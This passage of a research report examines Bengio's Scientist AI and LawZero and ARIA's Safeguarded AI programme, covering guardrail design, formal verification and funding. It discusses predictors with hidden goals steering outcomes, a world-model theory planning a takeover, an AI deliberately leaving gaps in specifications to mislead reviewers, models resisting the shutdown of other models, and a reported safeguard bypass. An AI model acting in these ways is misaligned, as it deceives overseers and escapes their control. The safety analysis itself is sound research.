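|---|---|---|
| Nobody may die | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| No hospital may lose power | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| No home may lose power | 0.05 | 1 |

The weighted average is about 0.054. If the limit is 0.1, a guardrail that averages will allow the action. A guardrail that rejects anything forbidden under at least one plausible meaning will block it, unless 0.05 is too low to count as plausible. The paper describes both methods, in different passages, and contains no equations that would settle which one is intended. The paper on Bengio's bound involved the same choice, between the average and the shortlist, and its guarantee applied to the shortlist.

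The long-term plan has about a Level 2 world model, a Level 2 specification and a Level 6 verifier on the joint paper's scales, still short of the Level 8 verifier needed for strong guarantees. These placements are inferences from the scales' definitions. The paper suggests adding a margin of error to each estimate and making the threshold stricter when the margin is wide. If the margin were reliable, it would raise the verifier to about Level 8, but standard methods for estimating such margins work best on cases like those already seen and may fail on the rare events that matter most to a grid operator.

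### Turning a predictor into an agent

An early objection to AI systems that only answer questions is that anyone can turn a good one into an agent. A power grid predictor, for example, becomes a controller once an engineer connects it to the power stations. Scientist AI would answer each question without any memory of earlier ones, but a short program that adds each result to the next question can supply that memory, along with a goal and the means to act. The paper describes this loop and acknowledges that a user might create one by accident.

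In response, the paper proposes that another copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. It also proposes restricting access to the system and relying on laws and treaties. These measures could stop a careless customer, but not someone who has a full copy of the system and removes the check. The paper acknowledges that technical measures alone are not enough.

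Unlike today's agents, whose goals are a by-product of training, an agent made in this way would have its goal written in the question, where other people could read it. However, the paper warns that choosing the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. If the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search for a plan may lead to a loophole in them.

A predictor can also influence the world when nobody has connected it to anything. Suppose the operator publishes its forecasts. If the predictor forecasts a blackout, thousands of people charge their batteries at once and overload the grid. If it forecasts no blackout, they do nothing and the grid keeps running. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, so training for accuracy does not determine which one the predictor gives, and a hidden preference could.

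The paper suggests asking how likely a blackout would be if nobody saw the answer, a question that has only one correct answer. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether publishing the forecast would cause harm. The forecast would be somewhat less useful to the operator because it leaves out how people will react to it.

Another concern is that one of the theories in the world model might have a hidden agenda, and make honest predictions for years before misleading the operator. The paper argues that the extra instructions would make such a theory longer and so less probable, and that planning a takeover would use computing power the network needs for accurate predictions. The first argument works well if the guardrail averages over theories, since a very improbable theory hardly affects the average. It works less well if the guardrail uses a cautious shortlist, which may have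 to include very improbable theories. The paper says that this threat needs more research.

Bengio later made turning the Scientist AI into an agent part of his plan. The February paper had already suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own guardrails, might be a better starting point than an untrusted agent with a guardrail added. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that building such an agent was the next step after the guardrail, and that his presentations had focused too much on predictors without agency. The new plan addresses the criticism that customers want agents. But the simplest argument for safety, that the system has no goals, no longer applies, because the finished agent would pursue the goals its users set.

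### The launch of LawZero

According to Time, Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila in March 2025 to work more directly on the risks of AI. He launched LawZero on 3 June and became its president and scientific director. The name comes from science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", which forbids robots from harming humanity or letting it come to harm.

LawZero (2025) said in its launch statement that it was responding to evidence of deception, self-preservation and misaligned goals in the most capable AI models. It had more than 15 researchers in Montreal. Mila hosted the project during its setup and remained its operating partner. Many of the researchers have connections to Mila, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

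Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that the team's first project was a guardrail for AI agents, which was the short-term half of the February plan. By April 2026 LawZero was working on both halves. It planned to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It also planned to retrain existing models with publicly available weights to see whether they could become more honest without losing ability. Positive results would be evidence that the training method works, but results from small models cannot establish how it would perform at the scale of the most capable AI.

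Bengio's stated reasons for creating a separate organisation mostly concerned AI companies. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions. OpenAI, like LawZero, had begun as a nonprofit, but he told Time that LawZero had the benefit of "hindsight of maybe what not to do". In 2026 he told Wiblin that the leading companies were too busy competing to try a different method, although he admitted he had not yet published the mathematics behind his own.

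These reasons explain why Bengio did not work inside a company, but not why he set up LawZero separately from ARIA, which is not a company and was looking for a nonprofit to fund. LawZero said it wanted protection from government as well as market pressure, but it did not link this to ARIA. Timing is another possible reason, since LawZero could begin work in June 2025 with the money it had, while ARIA did not plan to fund its nonprofit's main work until early 2026.

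### The board and the money

LawZero began to build a formal governance structure in January 2026, when it announced seven appointments to its board and a global advisory council (LawZero, 2026). Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, became chair. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) also lists the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Bengio as board members. Bengio told Goldman that the board would help decide whom to work with, how to share the research, and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". A safe predictor would need this protection as much as any other AI, since a government could ask it how to suppress opponents.

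Philanthropists paid for LawZero's first year. The launch statement names the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences is part of the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

| Date | Source of support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | The donors named at the launch, among others | About US$30 million |
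| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed; LawZero's total passed US$35 million |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | A donation of computing resources |
| September 2026 | Governments of Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

LawZero (2025) said the Gates grant would pay for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported the new funding total. LawZero (2026) announced a donation from NVIDIA that would help the team train and test parts of Scientist AI on a larger scale.

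ARIA's £59 million for the whole British programme was worth about $80 million when LawZero started, more than twice LawZero's $30 million, but it also had to pay for mathematicians, software developers and applications teams. The programme's machine-learning organisation would have had at least £21.6 million, or about $29 million, for two years, nearly the same amount as LawZero. Bengio told Axios that the $30 million would cover basic research for about 18 months (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). Both budgets were tiny beside the roughly $200 billion that large technology companies had spent on AI the year before, according to Time.

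The amounts mattered because the guardrail has to be as capable as the agents it checks. According to the summary of the Wiblin interview, a Scientist AI that could match the leading models would cost billions of dollars. The summary also mentions critics who think the plan would be less technically sound in practice than on paper, and might come too late because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replied that he could not guarantee success, but that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try.

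He had told Axios at the launch that governments might become backers, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany did. LawZero (2026) said the money would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which is more than C$160 million. LawZero announced a maximum of C$300 million, slightly less than these two sums combined. At 2025 exchange rates, that maximum is about £160 million, more than two and a half times the budget of Safeguarded AI but still far below the cost of a leading model.

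Public money may also make it harder for LawZero to stay independent. In 2025 Bengio told Time that he wanted to bring governments into LawZero's governance, even though LawZero promised at its launch to insulate itself from government pressure. He seems to have wanted several governments involved so that none could dominate, since he had told Axios that no single company or government should control very powerful AI. LawZero describes AI as a global public good, but the Canadian and German ministers who announced the funding stressed national or technological sovereignty. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms". These aims could conflict if, for example, another country asked for a copy of a successful guardrail.

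ARIA is not among the donors named at the launch or the later backers in the table. The launch list is incomplete, but there is no documented grant between ARIA and LawZero, and no documented donor to both. On this evidence, any shared funding was small or absent. The nearest connection is the Future of Life Institute, a LawZero donor whose co-founder Max Tegmark was a core author of the joint paper, but this does not link LawZero's funding to ARIA's programme.

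### LawZero and the nonprofit ARIA wanted

Three weeks after LawZero's launch, ARIA published the final call for its own machine-learning organisation. The two organisations would have had similar legal forms, sizes and missions.

| | ARIA's planned organisation | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United Kingdom, with most of the work and spending there | Montreal; Berlin office announced in 2026 |
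| Legal form | Nonprofit with an independent board | Nonprofit with its own board |
| Mission | Decisions about its AI must serve humanity and society | Safe-by-design AI, developed as a global public good |
| Main research aim | AI that builds and checks controllers for specific uses | A general predictor |
| First product | Tools for the rest of Safeguarded AI | A guardrail for existing AI agents |

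LawZero's location was the clearest obstacle to its taking the role itself, but it could have proposed a British affiliate with a separate board. ARIA (2024) had said in its first request that the organisation taking the role could be affiliated to an existing one, and the final call from Dalrymple's programme repeated this. LawZero had also raised about six times the £3.6 million in outside funding that ARIA required, although it would have needed its donors' agreement to spend any of that money in Britain. There is no evidence in the sources that LawZero considered setting up an affiliate.

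The research plans overlapped most in world modelling and in the use of neural networks to estimate probabilities, but they differed in purpose. ARIA's organisation would have spent two years helping other teams to produce controllers for a small number of uses, to a fixed timetable, with a world model and a specification for each use. LawZero wanted a single system that could judge an action in any field, including fields for which nobody has written a formal model. ARIA's approach promised a grid operator a stronger guarantee about one grid, while LawZero's weaker guarantee might also cover other AI systems the operator used, such as an assistant that answers email.

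The two programmes also differed over how far to rely on untrusted AI in research. In its call, ARIA asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work. Bengio told Wiblin in 2026 that companies should not use an untrusted AI to design its successor, calling it a "crazy, dangerous bet". Under Dalrymple's plan, researchers could accept help from an untrusted AI as long as a reliable program checked the resulting proof. LawZero had no such program to check a new training method or a learned world model, so it had more reason to care whether the AI helping to design them was honest.

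## ARIA cancels its machine-learning work, November 2025 to 2026

ARIA never funded the nonprofit it had spent a year planning. In autumn 2025, shortly before the application deadline, it cancelled the competition for the £18 million machine-learning award. Over the following year it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as electricity grids, appointed a new Programme Director and shifted the programme's applications work towards cybersecurity.

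### A decision just before the deadline

Full applications were due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection "so close to applications closing". He had told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. These conversations are undated in the interview but probably took place in September, since ARIA accepted short proposals from late applicants until 17 August.

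Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He had wanted a dedicated team to develop the abilities that the Safeguarded AI workflow needed, and in June ARIA had asked applicants to forecast general AI progress as well as their own progress. He now expected AI companies to produce many of those abilities soon without ARIA's help, which left too little for a specialised organisation to add.

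The decision came before the deadline for proposals, so it was not a judgement on finished ones. ARIA had paid some teams to prepare their proposals and had offered them meetings with Dalrymple and Bengio, so Dalrymple may have had a good idea of what they would propose. He expected to choose nobody, but did not say whether weak candidates were part of the reason.

Neither the interview nor the programme's new thesis names Bengio, although he was Scientific Director and machine learning was one of the two areas his role focused on. There is no documented comment from him on the cancellation.

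### New applications and a new director

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 1 October 2025 | ARIA stops the machine-learning competition |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA publishes Dalrymple's explanation |
| By early April 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of applications to physical systems |
| By May 2026 | Ammann succeeds Dalrymple, who becomes technical adviser |
| May 2026 | ARIA publishes a new thesis and a £20 million cybersecurity call |
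| 1 September 2026 | Planned start of the first cybersecurity projects |
| By mid-October 2026 | ARIA has announced eight projects |
| End of November 2027 | Planned end of the projects |

Nine teams were already working on the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish and considered extending the work of a few of the most successful. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the cancelled second phase at £8.4 million. That phase was meant to turn research on grids or medicine supply chains into a product or pilot by the end of 2027.

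ARIA emphasised continuity when it described the leadership change. According to its programme page, Dalrymple decided to step back after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, and Ammann had already been running it with him. She had previously founded Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation that brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists. ARIA said that the existing tooling teams would keep their contracts, funding and objectives. No source links Dalrymple's decision to the cancellation.

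The change may also have ended Bengio's role. In mid-October 2026, ARIA's list of the programme team named Ammann, Dalrymple and three colleagues, but not Bengio. This is weak evidence, since the list may never have included him.

In the new thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tooling area, to widen that area's scope and speed up delivery, but does not say which teams received the extra money. The published figures are hard to reconcile with a total of £59 million. ARIA's earlier calls for theory, software, social science and first-phase applications came to £26.5 million. Adding the £18 million and the £22 million that ARIA has since awarded for cybersecurity gives £66.5 million. Either some of the earlier calls cost less than planned, or part of the £18 million went elsewhere, or the budget has grown.

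### A common language for models

In the new thesis, Ammann describes a toolkit that would let many AI agents write models, programs and proofs while people check the parts that everything else depends on. It keeps Dalrymple's world model, safety specification and verifier, but applies them to software and computer hardware as well as physical systems.

A model of an electricity grid has to combine several kinds of behaviour. Voltages change continuously, switches are either open or closed, storms arrive at random, and a neural network may control the settings. Engineers have a good modelling language for each of these, but the languages are hard to combine. Ammann wants a common foundation for expressing and combining all of them.

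The foundation would come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. A circuit diagram, a flow chart and a map of chemical reactions all consist of objects joined according to rules, so one theory can describe them all. If the theory also explains how the properties of the parts determine those of the whole, engineers can verify two substations separately and then work out which properties the connected system will have. Ammann compares the ambition with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases.

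The language should also accept very general systems. Many verification tools require a finite list of possible states, but ARIA would require only that a system's states be σ-compact, which roughly means that a sequence of bounded regions can cover all of them. The real numbers qualify, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on eventually include every number. A model could therefore include a voltage without setting a maximum for it.

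The same framework has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty (unknowns with an agreed probability) and Knightian uncertainty (unknowns without one). Suppose records show that demand exceeds a power line's capacity on 2% of evenings, when a new type of switch has to act to prevent a blackout. The switch's failure rate is between 1% and 5%, but nobody knows where in that range. If switch failures are independent of demand, the chance of a blackout on any evening is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. The system would fail a specification that allows at most 1 in 2,000, because the verifier has to use the worst failure rate in the range.

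ARIA asked its theory teams for a single definition of these languages, about the length of a dissertation. Seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by August 2026, according to ARIA's list.

### Storage, certificates and human review

Existing proof software is designed for a few people editing text files. Under the new plan, a database would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, and each AI agent would work on its own copy. The database could reject any change submitted without a valid proof. Anything it stored as a theorem would then be true, if the proof checker and its axioms were sound.

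This helps when agents make changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one agent might let a maintenance server connect to a substation, while another lets engineers' laptops connect to the maintenance server. An ordinary version-control system might accept both changes because they affect different lines of text. The planned database would report that the two changes together break the rule that no laptop can reach a substation, even indirectly.

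A conventional proof may be out of reach for complicated systems. Ammann's alternative is a **neural certificate**, a mathematical object that AI finds by training a neural network and a much simpler program can check. The classic version, which uses no neural network, is a Lyapunov function. It works like the energy of a ball in a bowl. The ball loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, so engineers can tell where it will stop without tracing its path. For a power grid, they would look for a number that falls in the same way as the frequency returns to normal after a disturbance.

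When the system is partly random, the number V has to satisfy different conditions. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every state that counts as a blackout, and on average it never rises:

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state).

It follows that

P(a blackout ever happens) ≤ V(starting state).

If V starts at 0.0001, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 under the model, however long the system runs. This follows from Ville's theorem, which Bengio and his co-authors also used in their bound on harm. A network proposes V, and a checker searches for a state where one of the conditions fails. If the checker finds one, the network trains on it. If the checker proves that none exists, the operator has a certificate.

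A badly trained network therefore wastes time, but a sound checker prevents it from producing a false guarantee. Amortised inference, which lacks this protection, does not appear in the new thesis. So ARIA seems to have dropped the part of its plan closest to Bengio's method, though Ammann doesn't present this as a reason for the change.

If AI writes the proofs and a program checks them, people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The toolkit would show them unusual cases, hidden assumptions and examples that a draft specification wrongly allows. ARIA also wants proofs that a regulator can check without seeing a company's secrets.

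### A verified network for the grid

In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The worked example closest to this firewall in ARIA's May 2026 cybersecurity call is a control system for networks that use WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections.

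Suppose a grid company has a control room, a substation and an engineer's laptop, all on the internet. WireGuard provides encrypted tunnels between them. A separate program, the **control plane**, sets which devices may connect to each other and gives each one the keys and addresses it needs.

The model describes the control plane as a set of states and events. A state records the enrolled devices, their keys, the company's access policy and the settings issued to each device. An event changes the state, and there might be five types: enrolling a device, approving it, replacing its key, changing the policy and revoking access.

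The specification is that a device can learn about and reach another only if the control plane has authenticated it and the policy allows the connection. An AI has to prove that this rule holds when the network starts, and that if it holds before an event of any type, it still holds afterwards. Together these show that the rule holds after every possible sequence of events. With five types of event, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 events, too many to test, but the proof has to deal with only the five types.

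If the program revoked the stolen laptop's access but left its key on the substation's list of permitted devices, the thief could still connect. Testers might miss the error if they checked only that the laptop had disappeared from the main register. But the proof would fail at the revocation step, and the AI could not complete it until someone corrected the program.

A small trusted checker then confirms each step of the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But a flaw in the checker could undermine every proof that relies on it. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find such flaws, so its call is also open to teams that want to verify the checker itself. Researchers have already done this for one checker, Candle, down to the machine code that the computer runs.

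The guarantee still rests on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| WireGuard's encrypted tunnels are secure | An attacker finds a flaw in the tunnel software |
| The identity system issues credentials to the right people | An attacker tricks a help desk into issuing one |
| The access policy is right | The company lets every laptop reach every substation |
| Everything beneath the verified program works as modelled | A compiler introduces a bug, or a chip leaks a key |

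Even the rule about revocation involves a choice that the checker cannot make. If the substation is offline when the company revokes the laptop, it cannot receive its new settings. The specification could require the substation to refuse all connections until it has the new settings, which might lock out an engineer during an emergency, or it could allow a delay, which a thief might use.

The proof also does not show whether the control room's commands are safe, which is the kind of question Safeguarded AI began with. The control room is authorised to reach the substation, so it could still send settings that cause a blackout. To rule that out, the operator would need the model of power flows and weather that the original programme set out to build.

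### The cybersecurity projects

The call offered three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified software, and a "red team" £2 million to £3 million to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. The red team can watch the work throughout. Its attacks are useful because proving that software meets its specification does not show whether the specification omits something.

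ARIA liked enough of the proposals to go beyond its plan, and backed eight projects with £22 million in total. According to ARIA, the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for further blue teams to apply, and now reviews applications every quarter.

The call gives an example of how a team could contain an AI agent. Each agent would run in its own compartment and hold unforgeable digital tokens for the tools, files and websites it may use. An assistant that reads a grid company's email might hold a token for the calendar but none for the power stations. If a malicious email took control of the assistant, the assistant could tamper with the calendar but not change the grid's settings. The proof would cover only the limits on the agent's access, so an agent that legitimately controls a power station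 could still misuse it.

Another example is software that passes all of an AI system's output through a fixed series of checks. A team would prove that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are accurate. Such software could ensure that every action goes through a guardrail like Bengio's, but the guardrail would still have to identify the dangerous ones.

Published criticism of ARIA has concerned its grants in general more than this change. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers questioned whether public money for American companies benefits Britain, and noted that ARIA does not normally take shares in the companies it funds or rights to their intellectual property. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. The cybersecurity call admits companies, which the machine-learning award had excluded,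 and lets them own the software they produce. However, they must publish their specifications and proofs and normally do most of the work in the UK. If they take no steps towards using the software within a year of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require them to release the software.

### Did the abilities arrive by default?

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In October 2026, about a year after ARIA stopped the competition, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The proofs cover the compiled code that computers run, so they also catch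 errors that a compiler introduces. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody could read that much, so the result depends on an automatic checker.

In November, Google DeepMind reported a similar success with Signal, the encryption protocol that WhatsApp also uses. Its AI agents took four weeks to write more than six million lines of proof about the protocol's core code, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). People reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the work did not cover the whole Signal app and that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped it up.

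These results come from the companies that built the AI, and they concern software, whose rules people have written down in full. The cancelled area also covered modelling physical systems and training controllers for them. METR's measurements, which helped to convince Dalrymple, also tracked progress on software tasks. They were good evidence that AI would soon write proofs about programs, but weaker evidence that it would soon build an accurate model of a power grid in a heatwave.

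Specifications remain a weak point even for software. Inc. Russia reports a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. It also quotes Will Wilson of Antithesis, a software-testing company that spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his experience fits ARIA's reason for hiring a red team. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes the related point that software in use can behave in ways its designers did not anticipate.

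In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, where she made her case for the cybersecurity call, Ammann conceded that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. She still argued for going ahead because a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, while finding and fixing them one at a time favours attackers. AI that finds bugs helps both sides about equally, but defenders also have to install the fix, which can take months on old systems that must keep running.

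ARIA says its programmes should achieve things that are unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning award largely because it no longer met that test, and the new plan's work on proof-writing AI for ordinary software may not meet it either. By late 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind were verifying widely used software, and investors had put $70 million into &Truth and $295 million into Harmonic, two start-ups in the same field. The case for public money is stronger for less profitable work, such as components that fit into old power-grid equipment, open specifications that others can inspect, and models that combine software with physical systems.

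### Less hope of an international agreement

In the new thesis, Ammann gives another reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. She refers readers to the November interview for discussion of the changes, but Dalrymple does not mention international agreement there, so this reason is less well documented than the speed of AI progress.

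The original plan was for a successful demonstration on a grid to show rival companies and governments that they could restrict powerful AI and still profit from it. ARIA says on its programme page that this plan assumed developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events have proved the assumption false. If attackers can use powerful AI without a gatekeeper, a safe controller on one grid does not stop them from attacking another. A verified network would protect the grid even if no one had agreed to restrict AI.

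There is good evidence that better protection against cyberattacks is needed. Governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But a verified firewall could not have replaced repairing those flaws, because a public website has to accept requests from strangers. ARIA estimates in its own call that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from purely technical attacks. The rest comes from methods such as deceiving employees or compromising suppliers, which the proofs do not cover.

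ARIA's decision to cancel the demonstrations makes more sense if the loss of hope for an agreement is considered together with the speed of AI progress, because a demonstration at the end of 2027 may come too late to influence how companies deploy AI. The loss of hope does not explain the decision by itself, since the demonstrations were meant to help bring about an agreement, and cancelling them removes one way of persuading sceptical governments. A grid operator might also want a certified controller without a treaty. Ammann still holds a smaller version of the original hope, that verified systems in real use will change what engineers and governments believe is possible.

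### Whether the AI will remain steerable

The plan also depends on AI systems that ARIA does not control. With no secure organisation to adapt models for the programme, ARIA now expects its teams to use whatever models are available. It will publish its toolkit for everyone, including AI companies, and Dalrymple hopes the companies will use it to train their next models. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program has to be correct in every case to pass. Such training could also make the models more capable in general, which would be awkward given the programme's concern about the pace of AI progress.

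A sound checker rejects false proofs, but it doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the right one. Suppose an AI drafts the rule for the grid company's network and leaves out the connection that engineers use for software updates. The proof could still be valid, and a tired reviewer might miss the gap. An AI seeking access to the substation could leave the gap on purpose and then choose reassuring examples to show the reviewer. The AI's honesty therefore matters more as people rely on it more to write and explain specifications.

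Ammann acknowledges this in a list of open questions. Her approach assumes that AI can speed up verification without anyone trusting it blindly, but how much it can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. She asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", and says her team will keep monitoring how well alignment methods work as models improve. There were already reasons for doubt in 2026, including a Straits Times report that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. Bengio's nonprofit starts from a less hopeful view of frontier models.

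If AI models became much harder to steer, ARIA's teams could still check proofs from a model they distrusted, but people would have to write and review more of the specifications themselves. That would bring back much of the expert labour that AI was supposed to save. ARIA no longer has its own machine-learning organisation to develop an alternative.

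## LawZero's safety argument of July 2026

In July 2026, LawZero published the mathematical case for its plan, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio and 15 co-authors argue that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through goals of its own. Their argument concerns the training process and allows for neural networks whose probabilities are only roughly right, whereas Bengio's bound of August 2024 covered the risk of a single action and assumed exact probabilities.

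LawZero (2026) released the paper on 2 July, and a later version is dated 14 July. The acknowledgements list ARIA among the funders, with LawZero, Mila, the Gates Foundation and several others, without specifying which author or what work ARIA supported. Some authors work at Oxford, at Berkeley or for Arb Research, a consultancy, so ARIA's support may have been a grant outside LawZero.

### Goals that nobody chose

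LawZero wants to prevent **implicit agency**, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to see in the system's answers. Like the plan of February 2025, the paper attributes this behaviour to training AI systems to imitate human writing and rewarding them for answers that people like.

Bengio sees recent experiments as evidence that imitation matters. He told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI models had disobeyed instructions to protect other AI models from shutdown. Protecting others brings a model no obvious reward, but people often do it. Wiblin pointed out that sceptics can dismiss such results as role play.

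The remedy depends on the difference between predicting an agent and being one. For example, a model that makes predictions for a power grid may need to forecast that a trader will lie about how much electricity he can supply. It can do so without learning to lie, provided that its training treats the trader's words as something to explain rather than copy.

### Training on explanations

Training begins with **contextualisation**, which Bengio had described in April. Software separates facts from things people have said, and turns anything said into a "communication act", a record of who said it and when. For example, "Line A is sound" in an inspection report becomes "An inspector wrote on 3 May that line A is sound", which is true even if the line is worn. Greetings and expressions of taste, which are neither true nor false, also become true statements about what somebody said.

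The paper sets out what this software must achieve but gives no algorithm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose a form for each database as a whole, so nobody would have to judge millions of statements one by one. A database of readings from a faulty sensor would then enter the training data as fact, but Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference.

The predictor then learns to explain the records. Whenever a record contains a claim, training must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. Suppose ten engineers, writing in different years, report that line A sags in hot weather. The predictor could treat these reports as ten unrelated events, or explain them all with one fact about the line. The single fact is a simpler explanation, and it also predicts what an eleventh engineer will write. A shared rumour could explain the reports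 just as simply, so the predictor must check both explanations against other evidence, such as measurements of the line.

A network called the **Explainer** proposes unobserved facts to consider, and the predictor estimates how likely they are. The predictor then averages over the possibilities, as in Bengio's earlier plans, and can show the user which facts it relied on. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes a similar pairing of a generator with a neutral estimator.

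Wiblin asked whether this would work in politics or psychology, where almost every record is a communication act. Bengio replied that the proofs and program outputs are there mainly to teach the predictor the grammar of factual statements, which people can then use to ask about any subject. If the predictor knew too little about a subject, he said, its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the transfer to new subjects as an assumption that researchers should test. It also acknowledges that, after finite training, some questions may still get overconfident answers.

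The target of training is the posterior, which the paper writes as Pₙ because it rests on a fixed set of n records. The training objective J measures how far a predictor Q is from that target:

J(Q) = 0 if Q = Pₙ, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise.

A predictor therefore scores best by reporting exactly what the prior and the records support, which is what honesty means in the paper. An honest predictor can be wrong if the records are poor, but no preference about what happens next affects its answer.

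### No reward for consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup to illustrate the danger of rewarding accurate forecasts. If he wants his prediction to be right, he can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

Consequence invariance removes the reward for this. The rule lets training score the predictor on how closely it matches the posterior, but not on what happens after it releases an answer. It also forbids less obvious kinds of selection. Suppose a grid company trains 20 versions of a predictor, uses each for a month and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. The company may have picked the version best at making its forecasts come true. Under LawZero's rule, it would have to choose a version using only the records it had before training. It could add the events of those months to the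 records for its next predictor.

The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers when asked, but training never favours a predictor for causing them.

The paper also expresses the rule as a symmetry under every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes how it updates the predictor. The paper proves that the posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained predictor need not have it, because its errors may not be symmetric.

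In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line of whole numbers, one step at a time. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a hidden goal of moving the marker to +5 would forecast 75% when the marker is left of +5 and 25% when it is right of +5. But left and right are interchangeable under the prior, so a symmetrical predictor that forecasts 75% at +3 must forecast 25% at −3. At −3, the marker would then tend to move away from +5, so the predictor cannot steer it to +5 from every starting point.

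The paper points out a gap in this protection. A predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0 satisfies the symmetry, because 0 is its own mirror image. More generally, the symmetry helps only where a harmful outcome has equally probable counterparts, and the paper does not analyse how often real harms have them. It is also not easy to check from a system's behaviour that its training had this property. The exact relationship between the symmetry and the plain ban on rewarding consequences is an open question.

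### Separate code that makes the decisions

An ordinary program, which LawZero calls the **scaffold**, makes every decision about what to do, such as whether to search a database or release an answer. Its criteria must be explicit, and people must audit them.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving the user this figure would lead to harm. The scaffold therefore returns "noprediction".

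The formal rule compares log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The scaffold withholds an answer if

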